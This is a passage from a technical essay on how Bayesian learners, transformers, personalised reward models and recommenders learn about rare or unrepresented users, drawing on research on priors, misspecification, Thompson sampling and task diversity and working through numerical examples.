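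Two more experiments tested simpler ways to prepare for distant tasks. Increasing the variance of a normal training distribution did not help with large shifts and worsened performance on ordinary tasks. Giving more weight to the unusual tasks already in the training data, so that the whole range counted about equally, slightly improved performance on large shifts for Student's t-distributions, but the effect was practically negligible for another family of distributions.

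Slow Bayesian updating cannot fully explain the errors on distant regression tasks. When coefficients are drawn from a normal distribution, ridge regression is the exact Bayesian method, and with 64 examples for eight coefficients its prior has little effect. Azizian and Hasan ran ridge regression for comparison, and it did equally well at every shift. The transformers' accuracy varied with the shift, and additional examples helped them less as the shift grew. The transformers had apparently not learned to compute the Bayesian answer for kinds of tasks that were rare in training. Azizian and Hasan describe their evidence for the task-identification theorem as indirect because they measured prediction errors, not posteriors.

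### When a small share never becomes a prior

The logarithmic slowdown assumes that a user type that makes up one-thousandth of the data also has a probability of about one in 1,000 in the model. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small models may not learn such a type at all, even with unlimited data.

Their simplest setting is a mixture of 32 regression tasks, learned by a model that can store a fixed number of features. They prove that the best model keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's share of the data multiplied by the variation the feature explains. In their experiments, a task's second feature explained a quarter as much variation as its first, its third a ninth as much, and so on. The tenth feature of a task with a 10 percent share therefore has the same utility as the first feature of a task with a 0.1 percent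 share. If users work the same way, the model learns about ten features of a common type of user before it has room for the first feature of a rare type.

Training makes this worse because, in a small model, updates from common tasks overwrite what it learned from examples of the rare task before more arrive. A larger model eventually has little error left on the common tasks, so their updates become weak and its knowledge of the rare task can accumulate.

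Huang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, into ordinary pretraining text at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. Models also learned less from the same number of examples when they arrived in bunches with long gaps between them.

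The largest of these models is very small by current standards, and neither task involves a person's preferences. A frontier model can presumably retain much rarer patterns. Still, a user type's share of the training data is an optimistic estimate of its prior in a small model, such as one a developer might use to score answers with little compute.

### When the assistant's own answers determine the evidence

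The analysis so far assumes that the model's actions don't affect which user choices it sees. An assistant in use learns mostly from reactions to its own answers, and a user's rarity can then slow its learning far more.

Thompson sampling, a standard method for acting while learning, draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) shows that when the true hypothesis has a small prior probability p, the total loss over T rounds can grow in proportion to √(T/p). The proof covers the case of two actions and two hypotheses, and the paper gives a matching lower bound. If p falls from one user in 1,000 to one in a million, log(1/p) doubles, but √(1/p) grows by a factor of about 32.

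The lower bound comes from a case where one of the assistant's options reveals nothing about the user's type. Suppose both types of user react to short answers with the same mild approval and differ only in how they react to long ones. With a prior of one in 1,000 on the type that prefers long answers, Thompson sampling tries a long answer with a probability of one in 1,000 each time. The posterior doesn't change until the first long answer, which takes 1,000 answers on average. If the user could choose between long and short answers, they would correct the assistant within about eight choices.

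This is a worst case, and real users often complain when an answer is too short. Liu and Li also note that they assume no structure connecting the hypotheses, whereas real types of user have much in common. But they conclude that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general, and an assistant that always gives the answer most likely to please would explore even less.

### Guarantees for the average user

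Other results bound the damage from a wrong prior without using any particular user's share of the population. They bound only the average over everyone the system serves, so that average can be low even if the system serves a few users very poorly.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare Thompson sampling under a correct prior with Thompson sampling under a wrong one. Over H rounds, the difference in expected total reward is at most

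2 × H² × TV × B

B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions. TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of users. One factor of H arises because the wrong prior can change the assistant's action in any round, so the probability of at least one change is at most 2 × H × TV. The other arises because a change can affect the reward in all H rounds. The researchers also construct cases, with many more actions than rounds, in which the loss is within a factor of about four of its upper limit.

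If a developer's training data omit a group that makes up 1 percent of users, the total variation distance between the training users and the actual users is 0.01. If each user asks five questions and each answer earns between 0 and 1 point, the average loss is at most 2 × 25 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.5 points out of a possible 5.

The actual average can move much less than that. Suppose the assistant serves the other 99 percent of users as well as before but scores 0 instead of the full 5 points with each omitted user. The average falls by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 points. A developer who watches only the average would see a decline of about 1 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from noise in an ordinary evaluation.

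A limit on the average loss guarantees only that a group's loss is no larger than that limit divided by the group's share of users. For the omitted 1 percent, a limit of 0.5 points on the average gives a bound of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 points. This is ten times the most anyone can lose, so the guarantee provides no protection for this group.

Evidence will eventually outweigh a prior that contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the correct hypothesis some positive probability. Simchowitz and colleagues argue that this is not enough for systems with little time to learn, such as a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. In one of their simulations, with six actions and ten rounds per task, a system that had learned only the average reward of each action from earlier tasks remained well behind one with the correct prior. A system that had also learned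 which rewards rise and fall together came close to the one with the correct prior after 5,000 exploratory tasks. Knowing that people who like one thing tend to like another is especially valuable when a system has only ten rounds to learn from.

Total variation measures how many users differ between two populations, but not how much they differ. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wasserstein distance, which accounts for both. It is the smallest average distance that users in one population must be moved to turn it into the other. The distance between two users is itself the Wasserstein distance between the data each would produce. When a model is trained on one population and used on another, the bound on its average excess loss grows by a constant times the distance between the populations. The constant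 depends on how sharply the loss and the model's predictions can react to small changes. Other terms depend on the number of training tasks and on the examples available from the new user, and no amount of pretraining reduces the term for the user's own examples.

In the two-type example, with choices coded as 0 and 1, the distance between the types is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Omitting a 1 percent group of the rarer type shifts the population by 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. If the loss and the predictions change no faster than their inputs, the constant is about 4.8, and the omission adds at most 0.03 to the average loss, where the worst possible loss is 1. For the omitted users alone, the distance is the full 0.6 and the same term is 2.9, which again exceeds the worst possible loss.

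### How many kinds of user a few choices can separate

Ana's three choices could sort people into at most eight groups. In general, N two-way choices can separate at most 2^N kinds of user, whether or not the method is Bayesian. Five choices can separate at most 32 kinds, ten 1,024, and 20 about a million.

This is consistent with the earlier result that five longer choices bring a one-in-1,000 user to even odds, because the model there had to distinguish only one rare type from one common type and could assign the record of five longer choices to the rare one. In a population of 1,000 equally common types, each type is just as rare, but five choices produce only 32 different records. The model can therefore correctly name at most 32 of the 1,000 types, whatever the prior.

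A model needs considerably more choices to identify a user's type when users choose inconsistently. If users depart from their type's preferred answer 20 percent of the time, each choice carries at most 0.28 bits of information about the type, instead of one bit. Reliably identifying one of 1,000 equally common types takes about ten bits, so the model needs about 36 choices, even if every question is as informative as possible.

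A model seldom needs to identify a user completely. Suppose there are ten independent preferences, such as short or long answers and formal or casual tone, and each splits users in half. They form 1,024 combinations, so each combination fits about one user in 1,000. But to predict whether a user wants a long answer, the model needs to see only a few of that user's choices about length, and it can ignore the other nine preferences.

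*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) develops a theory of such shared structure. In its construction, a transformer compares the examples in the prompt with a set of reference tasks, works out where the new task lies among them, and combines their predictions. The number of training tasks it needs depends on how many independent ways tasks can vary, not on how many tasks there are. With enough training tasks, the rate at which further examples reduce the error no longer depends on the number of ways tasks can vary. A user with an unusual combination of familiar preferences can therefore be much easier to learn about than the rarity of the combination suggests, if the training users displayed each of those preferences.

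## What a model concludes about a user outside its range

A model needs more evidence to recognize a user of a rare type, but it can do so as long as the prior gives that type some probability. The prior gives an unrepresented type zero probability, so no amount of evidence can lead the model to it. Suppose the prior again comes from the two-type population, in which 90 percent of users pick the longer answer 20 percent of the time and 10 percent pick it 80 percent of the time. A new user, Ben, picks it 60 percent of the time. He fits neither type, but Bayes' theorem still divides all of the probability between them.

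### The closest type wins

After 100 choices, Ben has picked the longer answer 60 times, 20 more than the shorter one, so the odds in favor of the 80 percent type are 4²⁰ to 9, or more than 100 billion to one. The model now predicts an 80 percent chance that he will pick the longer answer next, and further evidence will only reinforce this prediction.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in general. When no hypothesis is true, the posterior gathers on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with q when the data come from p:

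KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

For Ben, the two divergences are

KL(60%, 80%) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105 nats

KL(60%, 20%) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.382 nats

Fudenberg (2024) gives a short proof for a finite list of hypotheses. For the closest type and any rival, the log of their posterior ratio is the log of their prior ratio plus one log-likelihood ratio per choice. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood ratio approaches the difference between the two types' divergences. Here the rival loses 0.382 − 0.105 = 0.277 nats per choice on average, so its probability shrinks toward zero. The priors add only a constant, so they affect how long the model takes (about eight choices to reach even odds for Ben) but not which type it settles on.

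The finite version assumes that observations are independent and that every type gives some probability to anything the user might do. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for much richer sets of hypotheses, under conditions on the size of the set and on how much prior probability lies near the closest hypotheses.

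Ben's extra loss of 0.105 nats per choice does not shrink as the model sees more of his choices. The one-in-1,000 user adds at most 6.9 nats of extra loss in total, and Ben adds that much every 66 choices. A model that ignored the evidence and always predicted 50 percent would have an extra loss of only 0.020 nats per choice on Ben. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review of the field, calls a wrong model somewhat more troublesome than a wrong prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

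The closest type in this sense can differ from the closest in percentage points, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the only two types pick the longer answer 50 percent and 99 percent of the time, and a new user picks it 80 percent of the time. In percentage points, this user is closer to the 99 percent type. But that type gives the shorter answer only a 1 percent chance, and the user picks it 20 percent of the time, so its divergence is 0.43 nats, against 0.19 for the 50 percent type. With enough data, the model assigns nearly all its probability to the 50 percent type, which has no preference, even though the user clearly prefers longer answers.

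The closest type also depends on which questions the user asks. Suppose one type wants short answers on every subject and the other wants long ones, each with 80 percent consistency. A new user, equally consistent, wants short answers about chores and long ones about health, and asks about chores nine times out of ten. The model settles on the first type. It predicts this user's choices about chores as well as any model could, but loses 0.83 nats on each health question. The average loss over all questions is only 0.083 nats, less than Ben's, even though the model is badly wrong about health, where the user may need it most.

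More data can make a flexible model worse. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) took data whose noise varied between observations and fitted regression models that assumed the noise was constant. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models that were farther from the truth. Users may well choose less consistently on unfamiliar topics, which would make the noise in their data vary too.

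### Confidence without fit

A member of the 80 percent type would make 60 or fewer longer choices out of 100 only about four times in a million. The posterior doesn't reflect this, because Bayes' theorem uses only the ratio of a record's probabilities under each type. Ben's record is very improbable under one type and far more improbable under the other. A type can therefore have a high posterior probability even if it fits poorly, as long as the others fit much worse.

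A user who picks the longer answer exactly half the time is equally far from both types. The log odds follow a random walk, rising or falling by 1.39 nats with equal probability after each choice. After 100 choices, there is a 77 percent chance that the model gives one of the types a probability above 99 percent. After 10,000 choices, the chance is about 98 percent, and either type is about equally likely to be the more probable one. A random walk also keeps returning to its starting point, so the model will eventually switch to the other type and will keep switching between the two.

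Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, derives the effect for a fair coin and two wrong hypotheses, which put the probability of heads at 45 and 55 percent. With equal priors, the posterior probability of one hypothesis after N flips is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(σ√N × Z))

where Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the log likelihood ratio for one flip. After 1,000 flips, σ√N is about 6.3, so a Z of 1 gives a probability of 0.2 percent and a Z of −1 gives 99.8 percent. Longer records make the result more extreme, but its direction remains a matter of luck. Berk had already constructed an example in which the posterior never converges.

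This instability occurs in practical statistics too. According to *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020), the posterior often concentrates entirely on one of the models being compared, and a moderate change in the data can move it to another. So an assistant could conclude with near certainty that one user prefers detail and that another with identical habits prefers brevity.

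The model would predict better if it stayed undecided between the two types. Giving the 80 percent type a weight of two thirds and the 20 percent type a weight of one third yields a prediction of 60 percent, which is exactly right for Ben. The Bayesian model passes close to this mixture before it becomes certain of one type. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, prove that a more cautious learner's predictions converge to those of the best mixture of types, which for Ben is this one. After each observation, this learner moves only a fraction of the way from its current probabilities to the Bayesian ones, and the fraction shrinks over time, for instance as 1/n.

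The cautious learner still finds the correct type when there is one, but it learns slowly, which is a problem for an assistant with only five or ten choices to learn from. Also, no mixture of the two types predicts a rate above 80 percent, even for a user who picks the longer answer 90 percent of the time.

When the assistant's answers determine the evidence, its confidence may never settle. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) classify the outcomes of Thompson sampling with two wrong hypotheses. The probabilities may converge on one hypothesis or fluctuate forever in a statistically stable pattern. A user who wants medium-length answers could cause this fluctuation, because short answers prompt requests for more, which count as evidence that the user likes long answers, and long answers prompt complaints, which count as evidence that the user likes short ones.

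### Preferences that the base functions cannot express

Reward models built from shared base functions allow a continuous range of users instead of a list of types, because each user has their own weights:

r(answer) = w₁φ₁(answer) + w₂φ₂(answer) + … + w_K φ_K(answer)

Cai and colleagues, *LoRe* (2025), and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) all use this form. Only the weights adapt to a new user, so these models can represent only users whose reward lies in the span of the base functions, which is the set of all functions the weights can produce.

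Suppose the base functions again measure only brevity and warmth, while answers also differ in citations. Carla's reward is 1 × brevity + 2 × citations. Only the brevity term lies within the span of the base functions. Given two equally short and equally warm answers, Carla picks the one with one more point of citations 88 percent of the time. The two answers score the same on both base functions, so the model predicts 50 percent whatever its weights are, and no number of such comparisons can help fit the weights.

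The missing feature also makes the model underestimate how much Carla values brevity. In a second set of comparisons, one answer is always a point shorter, and a coin toss decides which of the two is a point better on citations. Carla picks the shorter answer 95 percent of the time when it is better cited and 27 percent of the time when it is not, or 61 percent overall. The best-fitting weight on brevity is then 0.45, less than half the true value. The model therefore represents Carla as someone who likes brevity but chooses carelessly, even though Carla's tastes are as firm as anyone's.

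Correlated features can make the model's predictions worse. Well-cited answers tend to be longer, so suppose the better-cited answer is now always a point longer. Its advantage for Carla is 2 − 1 = 1, and she picks it 73 percent of the time. The model can attribute these choices only to length, so it gives brevity a weight of −1, when Carla's actual weight is 1. When neither answer has citations, Carla picks the shorter one 73 percent of the time, but the model predicts 27 percent. The extra loss is 0.46 nats per choice, about four times that of a model that predicts 50 percent. More comparisons of the same kind make the model more certain of the wrong sign.

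If the correlation is imperfect, the fitted weight on brevity is roughly its true weight plus the missing feature's weight times the change in that feature per point of brevity. In the example, this is 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. The fitted weight becomes negative when citations fall by more than half a point for each extra point of brevity.

Limits on the weights can also exclude users. *LoRe* requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on 60 synthetic users with conflicting tastes. With one base function, *LoRe* must give everyone the same reward, and it predicted 51 percent of held-out choices, about the same as guessing. A version that allowed negative weights reached 89 percent with one base function, because it could represent both people who like a quality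 and people who dislike it. *LoRe* matched this with two base functions, since one could serve as the opposite of the other.

The training data determine which features a model can use to fit a new user. Barreto and colleagues created synthetic users who each liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Their model could adapt to new users with new combinations of tastes when it learned its features from data that identified each rater. But if the features came from pooled data, fitting new weights for each user did no better than using one reward for everyone. This makes sense because if half the raters like adverbs and half dislike them, tracking adverbs does little to help a model predict the average rating.

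Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training raters and its loss on the whole population. As with Wakayama and Suzuki's bound, more examples per rater lower it only up to a point, whereas more raters bring it to zero. A new user's own comparisons can't extend the span, but training on a broader group of raters might.

An error in the data can also lead all of a model's base functions to learn the same irrelevant feature. Eldagla and colleagues found that *LoRe*'s published code formatted the chosen answers as plain text and the rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. All the base functions converged on this formatting difference, which predicted the preferred answer almost perfectly. Correcting the error lowered accuracy from about 98 percent to about 59 percent.

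It is unclear how much restricting a model to the span hurts real users. Cai and colleagues saw a slight improvement from one base function to two and no noticeable gain from more. This is weak evidence that people differ in only two ways, because users in PRISM, one of their datasets, averaged only six conversations each, too few to fit many weights. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from individual weights on PRISM or on the Community Alignment dataset, although their method did detect a strong artificial preference they had added to the PRISM data. The users' real preferences could lie outside the span, or they could be too weak or noisy to detect.

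### How a recommender can drop a minority it was trained on

A model can also exclude people who were in its training data. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies a recommender that starts from a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. A singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns of taste and gives each a singular value, which measures its strength. The recommender keeps only the strong patterns and predicts every rating from them. This low-rank approximation assumes that a few shared patterns explain everyone's tastes, which resembles the assumption behind base functions.

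Their theorem states that every majority user receives their favorite item, while every minority user receives a popular item that they don't like at all. It has four conditions:

- The majority and the minority like entirely different items and give zero to each other's.
- The strongest minority pattern is weaker than the weakest majority pattern.
- The recommender's cutoff for dropping patterns lies between these two strengths.
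- Everyone rates honestly.

For example, suppose 500 users like only novels, 400 like only cookbooks and 100 like only poetry, and each user gives a rating of 1 to what they like. Each pattern's singular value is the square root of its number of users, so the singular values are 22.4, 20 and 10. A recommender with a cutoff of 15 keeps only the first two patterns. Its predicted ratings for the poetry readers, who are 10 percent of the training population, are all zero, and since it breaks ties by popularity, it recommends novels to them.

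The second condition requires that the majority have no small niches of its own. If 50 of the cookbook readers instead liked only chess books, their pattern would have a strength of 7.1, less than that of poetry. The theorem would no longer apply, but the same recommender would drop both patterns, because its cutoff depends on the strength of a taste, not on whether the people who share it otherwise belong to the majority.

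In a related result, the recommender observes only some of the ratings and fills in the rest with the simplest table that fits. If it misses every positive rating of a minority item by a minority user, the sparsest such table contains only zeros for those items. Fedorova and colleagues show that missing as few as two ratings out of 100 can cause this, though they note that other tables may fit equally well and avoid the problem.

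They also tested a language model as a book recommender, in a setting that does not meet the theorem's conditions. They trained it on the reading histories of 85,238 Goodreads users and had it recommend two books out of four. At least one recommendation was correct for 98.8 percent of held-out users. But for readers of ten little-known authors, when the alternatives were popular books, the model recommended the author they had actually read only 7 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the author.

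The researchers retrained the model on altered data in which 80 percent of the users with popular tastes also had a book by one of the ten authors on their shelves. The rates rose to at least 90 percent. The original model had therefore given these readers' tastes too little weight but had not excluded them. The test groups had only 10 to 26 readers each, and the retrained model may have learned only that these ten authors were popular, not who enjoys them.

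### Zero probability and tiny probability

Whether a preference can have a probability of exactly zero depends on the kind of model. A reward model with fixed base functions gives zero probability to any preference outside their span, because no weights can produce it. The recommender does the same for a pattern it has dropped. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every sequence of words, so it never rules out any single choice. But the probability that matters is that of the rule behind the choices, which can be zero even when every choice is possible. The two-type model, for example, allows any choice by Ben but has no type that fits him.

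Pretraining text describes a very wide range of tastes, so a large language model probably assigns a nonzero probability to most preferences that people can put into words. No experiment could prove that the probability of a given preference is exactly zero, because any finite number of examples is also compatible with a small enough positive probability.

The difference appears only with enough evidence. Suppose we add a third type to the two-type model, one that picks the longer answer 60 percent of the time, as Ben does. The table shows the predicted probability that Ben will pick the longer answer next, assuming he has picked it exactly 60 percent of the time so far.

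| Prior probability of Ben's own type | After 10 choices | After 1,000 choices | With unlimited choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 58% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 58% | 80% | 60% |
| 1 in a million | 58% | 60% | 60% |

After ten choices, the three models make practically the same prediction. It is nearly right by luck, because the models are still undecided between the two wrong types. After 1,000 choices, the evidence favors Ben's own type over the 80 percent type by 105 nats. That easily overcomes a prior of one in a million but not one of 1 in 10⁶⁰, so the model with the smaller prior still predicts as if it were zero. With unlimited choices, any positive prior is enough, so even a prior of 1 in 10⁶⁰ leads to a different conclusion than a prior of zero.

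Few real users provide close to 1,000 comparisons. The Community Alignment users in Eldagla and colleagues' main test had a median of 225, and the researchers had selected them for having at least 50. In the data that Cai and colleagues used, only 40 annotators, who compared summaries of Reddit posts, had made thousands each. For someone who has made ten choices, it makes no practical difference whether the model assigns their type zero probability or very little. It matters for a long-term user, because an assistant that starts with a very low probability may improve over months, while one that starts with zero may repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

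Berk's theorem describes exact Bayesian learners, but a trained network may not stay within the support of its training distribution. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that the Bayes-optimal method for their training tasks can at best choose the training task closest to a new one. Some of their transformers did better than this.

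## When trained models learn tasks beyond their training distribution

Some trained networks learn tasks that have zero probability under the prior their training tasks imply. The clearest demonstrations come from small transformers that learn regression from examples in their input. In these experiments, the network's implicit prior was wider than its training population. A model may therefore be able to learn about a user missing from its training population, depending on what that user has in common with the training users.

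### New tasks from the same population

A regression task can represent a user. Suppose a user's rating of an answer is a weighted sum of eight features, such as brevity and warmth, plus random noise. The weights express the user's tastes, and each set of weights is one task. The model has to predict the user's next rating from the answers the user has already rated.

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues studied this problem using random numbers instead of answers and ratings. They drew a fixed set of training tasks from a standard normal distribution, trained a transformer only on sequences from those tasks, and tested it on newly drawn tasks. Each task had eight weights, the noise had a variance of 0.25, and the model saw up to 16 examples.

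They compared the transformer with two Bayesian methods. One has a prior that contains only the training tasks, and Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call it the memorizing predictor. It estimates a user's weights as an average of the training tasks:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, where p_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ²)

Here w_i is a training task, x_j and y_j are the features and the rating in one example, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The better a training task fits the examples, the more it counts. The other method is ridge regression, whose prior is the whole normal distribution:

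ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the features of all the examples, y contains the ratings, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression can produce any set of weights.

Suppose each task has a single weight, the only training tasks have weights of −1 and 1, and a new user has a weight of 0.5. In every example the feature score is 1 and the rating is 0.5. The memorizing predictor estimates the weight at 0.96 after one example and 1.00 after four. Ridge regression estimates 0.40 after one, 0.47 after four and 0.49 after 16.

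With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression, and above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768) it matched ridge regression on new tasks. The threshold is where training on more sequences from the same tasks stops moving the transformer's predictions away from ridge regression and starts moving them closer. They moved closer even though the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss.

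Even 32,768 training tasks leave large gaps in eight dimensions. By a rough calculation, if a model used the training task nearest to a typical new one, about a tenth of the variation in ratings would remain unexplained, more than three times the noise. Yet the transformer trained on that many tasks did as well as ridge regression, even on tasks halfway between two training tasks. At intermediate numbers of tasks, it also predicted better than a version of the memorizing predictor that blurs each training task into a bell curve of the best possible width, so imprecise memory doesn't explain the results either.

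However, the new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so they were like unseen users from a familiar population. The transformer had in effect inferred the population from a large sample, rather than treating the sample as the whole population. This is very useful for ordinary new users, but it doesn't show much about how well the model would learn about people whom the sampling systematically missed.

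The threshold also rose with the number of weights, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with eight weights to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. A smaller transformer needed only between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights toward zero during training, lowered the threshold but worsened performance.

### Tasks from a region missing in training

Goddard and colleagues deliberately left part of the population out of training. Their tasks had ten weights and a fixed overall size, so each task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap of that sphere, meaning all points within a certain angle of a central point. If each task were a user, everyone in the training data would have tastes within that angle of one person's tastes. They then tested each model with 50 examples per task, on tasks in bands that ran from the center of the cap almost to the opposite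 pole.

Models trained on narrow caps did well only on tasks inside the cap, although those trained on caps of 45° or more generalized somewhat beyond it. Models trained on caps with a half-angle of about 120° or more did well everywhere on the sphere. When the examples were noisy, the half-angle had to be about 135°.

The missing region is smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap that extends well past the equator contains nearly all of it. The table gives the shares of surface area and the mean squared error at the opposite pole for a model that settles on the closest training task. For comparison, a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

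| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere in 10 dimensions | Share in 3 dimensions | Error at the opposite pole with the closest training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 15% | 3.41 |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 105° | 78% | 63% | 1.48 |
| 120° | 94% | 75% | 1.00 |
| 135° | 99% | 85% | 0.59 |

The claim that transformers can learn a whole task space from a subset is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the subset that sufficed covered 94 percent of the space without noise and 99 percent with noise. A training population limited to the 105° cap, which omits 22 percent of the sphere, was too narrow.

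Still, the missing tasks were far from the training tasks. With a 120° cap, the training task closest to the opposite pole is 60° away, and using it is no better than always predicting zero. Exact Bayesian inference would at best pick that task, so the transformer's success there is a real exception to the limit. The threshold also doesn't seem to be determined by the share of the sphere the cap covers. When Goddard and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions to three, the transition stayed near 120°, where the cap covers only 75 percent of the sphere.

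For any cap wider than 90°, each missing task is also the mirror image of a training task. Reversing the sign of every weight turns a user who likes brevity and dislikes jokes into one who dislikes brevity and likes jokes. A model that has learned about one has learned much of what it needs for the other. This symmetry can't be the whole explanation, though, because a 105° cap also contains the mirror image of every task it leaves out.

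The general solution was a disadvantage when examples were few. Models trained on narrower caps beat ordinary least squares, the standard method without a prior, on new tasks from their own cap, while models trained on wide caps performed about as well as least squares. Least squares needs at least ten examples to determine ten weights, but training on a narrow cap already gives a model a good estimate of them. An assistant that can adapt to anyone may therefore serve typical users worse during their first few choices.

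Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models that differed in the width of the cap and the number of training tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap learned new tasks inside it but not outside. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap did well everywhere.

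### Why some gaps are easier to cross than others

A later theorem partly explains these results. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified one-layer transformer whose training tasks come from separate groups. For example, one group of users might care only about brevity and warmth, and another only about citations and humor. A user who cares about all four belongs to neither group, but this user's tastes are a weighted combination of training tasks, so they lie in the span of those tasks. The paper proves that the model's error on such a user falls to the noise level as the number of examples grows.

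If the new tasks tilt out of the span by an angle θ, the error approaches

q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of dimensions in the span and also the average variation in ratings due to a user's tastes. At 30°, a quarter of this variation stays unexplained however many examples the model sees. At 90°, all of it does. A six-layer transformer showed the same pattern in experiments.

Even a narrow cap spans the whole space, so every task on the sphere in the cap experiments was within the span. The theorem is therefore consistent with the success of wide caps but does not explain why narrow ones fail. One difference between the two settings is that Kwon and colleagues center each group on zero, so every taste is as common as its opposite, whereas users in a narrow cap broadly agree.

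Earlier experiments also showed that a model can fail on functions that are combinations of those it was trained on. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained 12-layer transformers on linear functions with 20 weights. Dense functions used all 20 weights, and sparse ones used only two. A model trained on an even mixture did nearly as well on each class as a model trained on that class alone, so having to select between familiar classes barely reduced accuracy. But a model trained only on sparse functions did poorly on dense ones, although any dense function is a sum of sparse ones. If each weight represents one of a user's tastes, the model had apparently learned to look for two strong tastes, which is the wrong approach for a user with 20 mild ones.

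Functions of different shapes caused worse failures. A model trained on straight lines and cosine waves predicted both well, but its predictions became erratic when a function combined substantial amounts of both. In another test, the training waves had an average frequency of 1, and fewer than one in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data covers than on any general ability to extrapolate.

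Azizian and Hasan's tests on distant tasks showed that transformers can also be fragile within linear regression. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems generalized poorly to regression targets from other distributions, and did much worse than gradient descent. The transformer had evidently learned a procedure that works on its training distribution rather than the general algorithm.

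Generalization also depends on the number of outputs. According to *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024), a simplified transformer can generalize under very broad assumptions when each task produces a single number, but tasks that produce several numbers are fundamentally different. A user's rating is a single number, so predicting ratings is closer to the easier, single-number case than writing a whole answer for that user is.

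*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a simplified model to derive a measure of how well the structure of the training tasks matches that of the new ones. The measure also predicts how well full transformers do on linear regression. In the simplified model, training on the same distribution of tasks that the model will later face is not always best. By analogy, training an assistant on a population that mirrors its actual users may not serve them best.

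### Memorizing and generalizing compete during training

A transformer above the threshold follows a more general rule, which makes it somewhat less accurate on its training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A list of 10,000 users' tastes takes far more space to write down than ridge regression, which takes one line. Training favors the simpler rule at first, but the model may later switch to the more accurate list.

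They treat the transformer's predictions as a weighted average of the memorizing predictor and a generalizing predictor, which for linear regression is ridge regression. The weights depend on

log odds of memorizing = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps. ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. More training tasks increase ΔK because the list gets longer. With just three fitted constants, the formula reproduced transformers' predictions almost perfectly in linear regression and two other kinds of task.

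The formula implies that generalization can be temporary. With a moderate number of training tasks, transformers first learned the general rule and did well on new tasks, then switched to memorizing the training tasks and did worse on new ones. Transformers with wider layers also memorized more. Huang and colleagues found that larger models learn rare tasks that small ones miss, so a larger model could help a rare user who is in the training data and hurt a user who is not.

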